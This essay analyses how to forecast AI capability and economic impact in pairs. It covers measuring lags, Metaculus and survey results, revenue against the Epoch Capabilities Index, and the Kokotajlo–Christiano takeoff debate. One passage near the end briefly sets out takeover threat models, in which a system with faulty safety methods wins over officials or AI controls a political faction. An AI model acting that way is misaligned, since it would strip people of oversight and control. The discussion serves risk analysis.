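How such a decision affects the measured lag depends on the wording of the capability question. Suppose the developer in the invented history had held its system back for an extra year, and everything after the release had taken just as long. C would have resolved in June 2028 and employment would have fallen in May 2032, so the lag would still be 3 years and 11 months and would not reflect the extra year. If C counted unreleased models, it would have resolved in March 2027 and the lag would be 5 years and 2 months. A reader might then blame cautious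 employers for 15 months of delay that the developer caused. The organiser can prevent both mistakes by recording the dates of the first published result and of the release, along with any features that the developer withholds.

A developer can use a model that it withholds from everyone else. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. A withheld model could speed up their research without affecting any public measure of uptake, so a pair about AI research needs an impact question that covers use inside the developer.

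Product design also affects the lag. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They cite this as evidence that diffusion is slow. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Much of the delay was therefore probably due to users having to pick the model from a menu, which OpenAI could change quickly.

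### Words, intervals and windows

"Adoption will lag" is true whether the wait is two months or 40 years, so no outcome could show that the forecaster was wrong. Narayanan's slide presentation of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". This excludes two months but could still mean 20 years or 70, and the essay states that it does not try to quantify probabilities.

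Forecasters can instead estimate the interval in years. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), they estimate how many years after AGI the world's real GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In March 2025 the median of 63 forecasters was 3.96 years, and the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.94 to 14.8 years. After 69 people had answered, the median was 3.35 years.

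A negative answer means that the growth comes first. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come at least 1.94 years before AGI. This is plausible because many specialised systems might transform the economy before any single system met a strict definition of AGI. A recovery from a disaster would not count, because GDP has to exceed its level in every earlier year. A negative lag is even easier to imagine for C and I. A recession could cut developer employment before any AI system met C, firms could stop hiring because they expected such a system soon, or METR could publish its result late.

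Metaculus forecasters gave a 4.9% chance that the growth would come more than 50 years before AGI, which is hard to believe. Since the growth hadn't happened by 2025, AGI would have to arrive after 2075. Some forecasters may expect that, but others may have chosen the end of the scale because they think AGI will never arrive and the scale has no "never" option.

A fixed window leaves room for "never", since an event that never happens falls outside the window. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance in October 2025 that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. The lag question had an upper quartile of 13.7 years at the time, which implies about a 76% chance that growth of 25% would come within 15 years of AGI or before it. The different growth thresholds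 and different forecasters may explain some of the gap, but leaving out "never" could explain all of it. If people answering the lag question assumed that the growth would happen eventually, and there was a 24% chance that it never would, the 76% would shrink to 0.76 × 76%, or about 58%.

A 15-year window is also very wide, so the 58% could mean that the growth will probably start within two years or that it will probably take more than ten.

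Another approach is to fix the interval and ask about the economy at the end of it. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) contains 33 such questions. In late October 2026, 35 people had answered the one about the world's average annual GDP growth, with a median of 7.41% and an interquartile range of 3.38% to 11.6%. The upper quartile had been 23.3% in June 2025 (Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual*, 2024), so the group had become much less confident in very fast growth.

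The series assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction, unless a question says otherwise. This is reasonable, but it means the 7.41% does not cover every AGI outcome. The growth question's deadline is a more serious problem. The question closes and resolves on 1 January 2036, and Metaculus' median date for the first general AI system is 8 November 2030. If both questions mean the same thing by AGI, there is about an even chance that it will arrive too late for five years to pass before the deadline.

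The growth forecast is also hard to reconcile with the lag forecast. A median lag of 3.35 years implies that the world will probably have a year of 25% growth within five years of AGI. If the 7.41% is an average over those five years, such a year is possible only if growth in the other four averages about 3.4%. It would be odd for growth to reach 25% once and then return almost to normal. Different small groups answered the two questions, so no individual forecaster necessarily contradicted themselves.

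A small prediction market, *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved will the U.S. nominal GDP double?*, shows why a question author should check what the answer would be without the capability. Nominal GDP includes inflation, and if it grew by 5% a year, which doesn't require AI, it would double in just over 14 years. An answer of "14 years" could therefore mean that AGI had no effect. The market also uses GDP in the calendar year after AGI is declared as its baseline. If AGI is declared in January 2030, the baseline is GDP for 2031, which leaves out about a year and a half of growth.

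### Why subtracting two medians fails

Many surveys collect a median date for a capability and another for an impact, and it is tempting to subtract them. Suppose that a forecaster thinks three worlds are equally likely:

| | Capability | Impact | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2028 | 2040 | 12 |
| World B | 2030 | 2033 | 3 |
| World C | 2036 | 2038 | 2 |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 | 3 |
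| Mean | 2031.3 | 2037 | 5.7 |

The median dates are eight years apart, but the median lag is three years. The two differ because the median capability date comes from World B and the median impact date from World C, and no world has both. The mean lag, however, always equals the difference between the mean dates.

The two lists of dates don't determine the median lag, because they don't show which capability date goes with which impact date. If 2028 went with 2038, 2030 with 2040, and 2036 with 2033, the lags would be 10, 10 and −3 years, with a median of ten. Across the six possible ways to match these dates, the median lag ranges from three to ten years, while the mean is always 5.7 years.

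Something similar may have happened on Metaculus. In November 2025, the median date for transformative AI was May 2042, and the median in Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was January 2055, 12 years and 8 months later. The median answer to the direct lag question was then 3.36 years. The definitions and thresholds again differ, and so do the forecasters: 163 people dated transformative AI, 114 dated the growth and 65 estimated the lag. To find out how much of the discrepancy comes from subtracting one median from the other, Metaculus would have to ask the same people for both dates and the lag.

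### When an event never happens

The mean loses its advantage if one event might never happen. If the table included a World D, as likely as the others, where the capability arrives in 2030 and the impact never follows, there would be no mean lag. A forecaster who left World D out would still report 5.7 years, even though the impact had become less likely. If the impact never followed in more than half of the worlds, there would be no median lag either.

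The chance of the impact within 2, 5 and 10 years of the capability avoids this problem:

| Impact follows within | Worlds A to C | Worlds A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% | 25% |
| 5 years | 67% | 50% |
| 10 years | 67% | 50% |
| Longer, or never | 33% | 50% |

These figures show that World D has made the impact less likely, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether it would take 60 years or forever. They also show that nothing happens between the fifth and tenth years, which neither the mean nor the median would reveal.

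An early closing date causes a subtler error by excluding long lags. Suppose a question about the lag closes at the end of 2037. By then, only World B would have had both events, so the only recorded lag would be three years. World A would have gone nine years without the impact, and World C one year. An organiser who collected only the completed lags would wrongly conclude that impacts follow quickly, because slower ones would not have had time to appear. With fixed windows, World A would count as a "no" for two years and for five, and World C would stay open.

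If the capability never arrives, there is no lag to forecast. The organiser should cancel the lag windows but keep the chance of the capability arriving and the chance of the impact occurring without it.

### The case for long lags

Electricity is the standard precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who electrified saw little gain in efficiency until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

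In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries adopted the 15 technologies they studied an average of 45 years after invention, and that they adopted newer ones faster.

Both numbers overstate the lag to expect after C. They count from when a technology first appears, when it may still be expensive and crude, whereas C requires an AI system that is already good at a day's programming and that customers can use. The comparable lag for electricity would start when electric motors could run a whole production line cheaply. Comin and Hobijn's average also includes countries much poorer than the United States.

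Narayanan and Kapoor have better arguments for long lags than the 40-year figure. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so AI has to learn it separately in each firm, and firms may refuse to share sensitive data. Where errors are costly, developers can't learn by letting the AI fail thousands of times. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades of cautious testing on roads.

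They also point out that many people who use AI use it very little. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

### The case for short lags

The survey behind those figures is also the main evidence for fast adoption. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. Among people with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the share of adults using it at 54.6%, ten points higher than a year earlier.

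Most of that growth happened outside work. From August 2024 to August 2025, use at work rose from 33.3% to 37.4% and use outside work from 36.0% to 48.7%, according to Quality Digest. Using a chatbot to plan a holiday raises the headline figure but not output per hour. Poleg reports from the same survey that in the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. The share of work hours saved was still small.

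The survey compared generative AI, which reached 40% of adults in two years, with the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each. They think generative AI adoption may even have been slower by some measures. At work, generative AI appears to be spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

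The AI Futures Project objects to counting hours because brief use can have large effects. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. It also thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

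Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the surveys measured different things. The lower figure is a better guide to how far AI has changed medical decisions, because it concerns one specific use.

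Much of the dispute is about which impact to measure. A change in government policy may need only one user, so the lag could be a day, whereas growth in national productivity requires millions of people to work differently. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, though it thinks more advanced AI would help overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, which the AI Futures Project expects within two to ten years. The two sides could therefore agree that the lag is short inside AI companies and long in steelworks, but still disagree about offices.

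The evidence on office work so far shows wide but shallow use of generative AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers used it, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half did. People who do similar work also differ greatly in how many tasks they use it for. Generative AI is unlikely to have changed how a team works if half the team doesn't use it.

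Economic outcomes are further behind. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, but does not establish that AI was the cause. It finds no clear link between adoption and employment. Most firms that the St. Louis Fed surveyed in its district expected AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the following year.

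### A lag forecast for C and I

Software development should be among the faster cases. Developers work on computers, no licensing board has to approve their tools, and many already use AI every day. However, firms still have to reorganise their teams. To state the lag, a forecaster can estimate when US developer employment will first be at least 10% below its level in May 2025, if C happens. Leila might answer:

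| First May with the fall | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before C resolves | 8% | 8% |
| Within 2 years after | 25% | 33% |
| 2 to 5 years after | 17% | 50% |
| 5 to 10 years after | 12% | 62% |
| Later, or never | 38% | 100% |

The organiser can check these answers against her 34% for May 2030. If C is equally likely to resolve at any time in 2027 or 2028, May 2030 will be about two and a half years after it resolves, on average. Her running total at that point has to be at least 34%, because employment can't be 10% down in May 2030 unless it has fallen that far by then. The running total is about 36%, so it is consistent with her 34%.

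As an outside comparison, the Metaculus labour hub's median forecast for 2035 is an 11% fall in developer employment, which implies slightly more than an even chance of a fall of at least 10%. On the same assumption, 2035 is about seven and a half years after C, when Leila's total is 56%.

Part of her 25% for the first two years comes from causes that don't depend on firms adopting the system that met C. She gives I a 14% chance even without C, because of recessions, jobs moving abroad and weaker AI systems. This partly explains why the 25% looks high beside the surveys, which have found no clear effect of AI on employment so far. To forecast only the speed of adoption, she could give the same five answers for the first year in which AI assists half of developers' working hours.

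## Scoring the two series and reading them together

Leila gave C, the eight-hour software test, an 80% chance. She gave I, the 10% fall in developer employment, a 34% chance if C happened. Her probability that C would resolve yes and I would resolve no was therefore 0.8 × 0.66 = 52.8%. Omar, another invented forecaster, gave C a 55% chance and I a 4% chance if C happened, so his probability for the same result was 0.55 × 0.96, which is also 52.8%. If that result occurs, Leila will have forecast C better and Omar will have forecast I better, but they would get the same score for the combined result.

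A logarithmic score can separate them. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse scores are more negative. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the combined score splits exactly into a part for capability and a part for impact:

| | Capability | Impact, given C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | ln 0.80 = −0.22 | ln 0.66 = −0.42 | −0.64 |
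| Omar | ln 0.55 = −0.60 | ln 0.96 = −0.04 | −0.64 |

The organiser should publish both the capability scores and the impact scores. One pair of questions is far too little evidence to judge any forecaster, but over dozens of pairs the capability scores would show whose views on AI to trust, and the impact scores would show whose views on the economy to trust.

### The 2025 survey

The nearest thing to a public test of paired forecasting is a survey about 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks. Others asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and for the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results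 at the end of the year:

| Question | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
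| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | nearly 900% |

Respondents forecast most of the benchmarks well, expected only about half the actual revenue, and greatly overestimated public concern. The contrast between benchmarks and revenue looks less sharp in the last column, where the forecast for Cybench was not much better than the one for revenue.

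Luck also helped with the FrontierMath forecast. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The pooled median fell between these and was almost exactly right.

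The error on Cybench came partly from an outdated starting value. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the expected rise of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

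Four more questions covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could resolve that question. These are loosely capability questions, but the answers depend on how OpenAI classifies its own models.

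Public concern is neither uptake nor an economic outcome, which leaves revenue as the survey's only impact question. It deserves a closer look.

### How much of the revenue error came from the baseline

The $4.7 billion starting value consisted of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. OpenAI's figure dated from August 2024 and was out of date by December. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting value, and the same growth from the corrected baseline gives:

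3.4 × $6.4 billion = $21.8 billion

On this calculation, the outdated baseline explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error. The other $8.6 billion came from underestimating growth, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 instead of 3.4.

The outdated baseline probably explains less of the error than the $5.8 billion suggests. The organisers had printed the August date beside OpenAI's figure, so a careful reader could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. A forecaster who did so and still answered $16 billion must have expected revenue to grow about 2.6 times a year. At that rate, $6.4 billion would grow to only about $17 billion, so correcting the baseline would have removed hardly any of the error. Epoch AI found that many of the respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple each year, which fits 2.6 better than 3.4.

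Confusing annualized revenue with the year's total, which was lower, probably explains little. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the year's total, and the other 22 didn't make clear which they used.

Other small groups made the same mistake. Seven people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and their median forecast was $15.7 billion. Nine people answered Metaculus' 2025 copy of the question for a Harvard student group, and their median was $18.2 billion. The result was above the upper quartile of forecasts in both groups.

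Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue. This is only suggestive, because all 111 revenue ranges were tested against the same surprising result, and even perfectly calibrated forecasters with similar information would sometimes all miss together.

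### Cotra's scorecard

Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts in December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and later graded them. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low, and she says she "completely bombed" that question. She notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

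Like some others, Cotra had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. She doubts that this makes her forecast a good one, because she had multiplied the starting value by the growth she expected. With the corrected baseline, her forecast would have been only somewhat too low. She still finished third in the whole survey, which shows how little one revenue question affects a ranking based mostly on capability questions.

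These results are too limited to show that capability is predictable and impact isn't. They cover a single year, and the five benchmarks aren't independent tests, because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Respondents came mostly through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Nobody asked them how much revenue they expected at a given benchmark score, so we can't tell whether the revenue error came from their views about diffusion, pricing or competition.

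### The 2026 forecasts so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026. The AI Futures Project says it also covers uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Cotra published her own forecasts for the end of the year, two of which make a useful pair. Her capability forecast used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and her uptake forecast used the combined revenue of the same three companies.

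Cotra's median for the index was 169, up from 154. Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra gave that model 167. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, and at that rate it would end 2026 at around 172. Several models have come out since September, including two that Anthropic released on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Cotra's median therefore looks slightly low. In April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, which is closer to the projected 172. If Epoch rescales the index before the end of the year, whoever resolves these questions will have to convert the old scores or leave the questions unresolved.

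For revenue, Cotra's median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. Five times would have been about $153 billion. These are the latest figures:

| Company | Annualized revenue | Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
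| Anthropic | $81 billion | 31 October | Anthropic, in its stock-listing filing |
| OpenAI | Close to $50 billion | End of September | OpenAI's chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | End of November | Unnamed sources; unconfirmed |

Anthropic's figure comes from The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, and both OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). xAI hardly matters because You and Bye put its run rate below $1 billion before SpaceX bought it.

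The two large companies together make about $131 billion, though their figures aren't strictly comparable. Cotra's median will therefore probably be too low again, but by much less than in 2025. An unconfirmed figure can also change who seems to have been right. The press put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion until *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure. At $70 billion, the total would have been about $151 billion, and Cotra's "fivefold" would have looked almost exactly right.

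### Four ways the series can combine

To read the two series together, someone has to decide what counts as fast. The most useful standard is the forecaster's own median: capability is fast if the index beats it, and uptake is fast if revenue does. There are then four possible results:

| Capability | Uptake | What it suggests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | People are finding paid uses for AI quickly | That the newest models caused the growth, or that the economy is producing more |
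| Fast | Slow | Price, unreliability, regulation, habit or a withheld release is limiting use | That AI is weak or harmless |
| Slow | Fast | Customers are catching up with existing models, or a small improvement made a product worth buying | That AI has secretly improved faster than the tests measure |
| Slow | Slow | AI is disappointing, or developers are holding it back | That progress has ended |

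The year 2026 looks mildly fast on both counts by Cotra's standard. Some of the revenue may come from wider adoption rather than better models. You and Bye think that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people adopted the existing ones. They ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether AI in general will saturate its market. Splitting revenue by model would not answer this question, because customers also move their old work to the new models.

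Fast capability growth with slow uptake is the easiest result to misread. Uptake may be slow because a system is withheld, like the unrestricted GPT-6 Astra, and a regulator who looked only at revenue would miss the danger from it. Or the benchmarks may measure skills that few customers need, in which case even free access wouldn't lead to much use. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to look at what customers with full access do with the model.

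Cotra's 2025 scorecard is an example of slow capability with fast uptake, since benchmark scores rose less than she expected and revenue rose far more. One possible reason is that usefulness can jump at a threshold. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed such a threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT turned GPT-3 from a niche product into a mass-market one. An agent that finishes 90% of its jobs may sell far better than one that finishes 70%, because customers can stop checking every step.

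If both series are slow, the cause may be a decision by developers rather than a technical limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. If they did, capability and revenue could both fall below forecast, then recover quickly when the developers changed their minds.

The uptake series should cover the whole industry, or at least its largest companies, because one company's revenue can stall while overall uptake grows. OpenAI's reported revenue was flat in October and November, which Hindustan Times attributes largely to a lacklustre reception for its GPT-6.2 model. But Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, and some of OpenAI's trouble was probably a loss of market share.

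Comparing both series in the same year also ignores the lag between capability and impact. A result of "fast capability, slow uptake" may only mean that it is too early to tell.

### Revenue plotted against capability

The AI Futures Project has drawn revenue and capability on a single chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it reports that the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. As a formula:

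revenue = starting revenue × 10^(rise in index / 15)

Each extra point therefore adds about 17% to revenue. The project extends the curve to estimate when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. For this estimate, its researchers guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached that milestone.

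The events of 2026 offer a rough check. From 154 at the start of the year to 167 in September, the index rose by 13 points, for which the formula predicts growth of 7.4 times. Actual growth depends on whose revenue one counts:

| Revenue counted | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $81 billion | 9 times |
| OpenAI | About $21 billion | $50 billion | 2.4 times |
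| Whichever earns more | About $21 billion | $81 billion | 3.9 times |
| Both together | $30 billion | $131 billion | 4.4 times |

The formula is roughly right for Anthropic and far too high for everything else. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found the same split, with Anthropic growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. Both companies were selling some of the best models in the world, so a gap that large must have causes other than model quality. Anthropic started from a much smaller base and took customers from OpenAI.

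A close fit is weak evidence of a law, because both series have grown steadily. Anything that grew tenfold a year would fit the index just as well, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Causation also runs in both directions, since developers use revenue to buy the chips that make the next model better.

The curve also can't continue for long. Another 47 points would take Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to $118 trillion, the output of the whole world in 2025. At 15 points a year, that would take just over three years. The AI Futures Project assumes that revenue growth will slow, and its median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. It also warns that the fit ignores profit margins and the share of computing power that companies devote to serving customers, and it gives more weight to a separate estimate based on how much AI speeds up coding.

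Another risk with paired questions is that an organiser may use one series to fill in the other, either by calculating a missing revenue figure from the index or by inferring hidden progress in AI from a jump in revenue. Revenue can rise without such progress. ChatGPT's advertising recently reached $3 billion in annualized revenue within a year of its launch, and selling more advertisements doesn't require a more capable model. Filling in one series from the other also hides any disagreement between them, which is what collecting both was meant to reveal.

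### Is AI becoming impressive faster than it becomes useful?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, but says revenue may be a counterexample.

The evidence for the first half of the remark is mixed. Models have become impressive quickly, but not quite as quickly as the people with the shortest timelines predicted. Respondents mostly had short timelines and were about right on benchmarks. But those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, by a margin small enough to be chance. Someone who thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about real work can expect high scores and still have long timelines. The AI Futures Project has also graded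 *AI 2027*, its own scenario of very fast progress, and estimates that actual progress is 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario's.

The second half is wrong if usefulness means revenue. A group with short timelines expected revenue of $16 billion, but customers were paying at a rate of $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". A proper test would compare the revenue forecasts of people with short and long timelines, but the survey's published results don't separate the forecasts by timeline.

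Patel's remark holds up better if usefulness means output. A firm's spending on AI is revenue for the developer but a cost to the firm, which benefits only if it sells more or spends less on something else. Customers who keep paying presumably expect to benefit, though some are still experimenting. Some revenue also has little to do with ordinary customers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and suggests that these customers probably include rival developers training models on Claude's answers.

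In software, activity can grow much faster than output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

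Some of the extra code may be waste, or may still need review and testing. More favourable explanations are that each release contains more improvements, or that people are using AI to write programs for themselves that they never publish. Downloads could also take longer to respond than releases. But anyone who used coding activity to measure AI's impact would have overestimated the increase in published software sixfold.

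Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. Mint reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Revenue per employee grew 4.7-fold in the latest year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Neither number measures what an engineer produces. AI can make code longer without making it better. Revenue per employee also depends on prices, demand, and Anthropic's heavy spending on computing power.

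One could therefore check whether a coding AI that passes C has become useful by asking about spending on coding tools, the number of software releases and the number of downloads. If spending tripled and the number of releases barely changed, Patel would be right about software, no matter how much the AI companies were earning.

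## Whether impact questions resolve in time to guide decisions

Counts of software releases and developers take months or years to arrive, which may be too late for some decisions about AI. How long policymakers can wait depends on whether the harm comes before or after the economic change that would warn of it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, disagree about which is likely to come first.

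### Why the harm could come before the growth

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people who forecast AI in order to make it safer should care most about the point of no return. This is his term for the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or a period of years in which people gradually lose influence over the future. His argument has four steps:

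1. Faster economic growth would be an effect of advances in AI. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing seem unlikely to cause it within twenty years, and better robots would themselves depend on AI.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The two effects may require different capabilities, and each follows its capabilities after a delay of its own.
4. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar. Otherwise, either could come years before the other.

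It follows that growth figures give a usable warning only if:

date of growth-raising AI + delay until growth + publication time + time to act < date of dangerous AI + delay until the point of no return

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the right-hand side could be smaller. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in many jobs, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. By contrast, a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Conquest can also be quick, and he notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

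An AI system might not need to conquer anything. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it could support the officials and experts who already believed the method worked. Other scenarios on Kokotajlo's list don't require a scheming AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe.

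Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. A commenter on the post objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. The UK's population had grown by about 0.39% a year since 1500, compared with a world average of about 0.08% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1000. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth would probably accelerate there first.

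Kokotajlo calls his view a strong opinion, lightly held. He says the arguments aren't conclusive, and that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth speeds up, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does.

Matthew Barnett adds in a comment that new technology can reduce output at first. He quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring. If AI also reduced output at first, growth figures would be misleading as well as late, because they would make AI look weak for a few years.

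### Christiano's four-year doubling

Christiano expects the economy to give more warning. The debate is about AI takeoff, which AI Impacts describes as AI's change from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

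He reasons that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and still useful. Before anyone builds AI that can double the economy in a year, people should therefore have AI that raises growth to perhaps 50%, probably years earlier. He considers economic output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

Takeoff speed has large consequences for policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the slower the takeoff, the less people need to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the ability to steer governments and companies.

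A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple model to show what the outcome depends on. The comment is evidently by Christiano, since its writer speaks as the author of the definition. The model assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output, and it holds human output at 1. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore nearly doubled in those four years, and ordinary human growth would make up the difference, so takeoff is just slow enough to meet the definition.

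If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had risen only from about 1.0 to 1.5 over the previous four years, so this would be a fast takeoff with much less warning.

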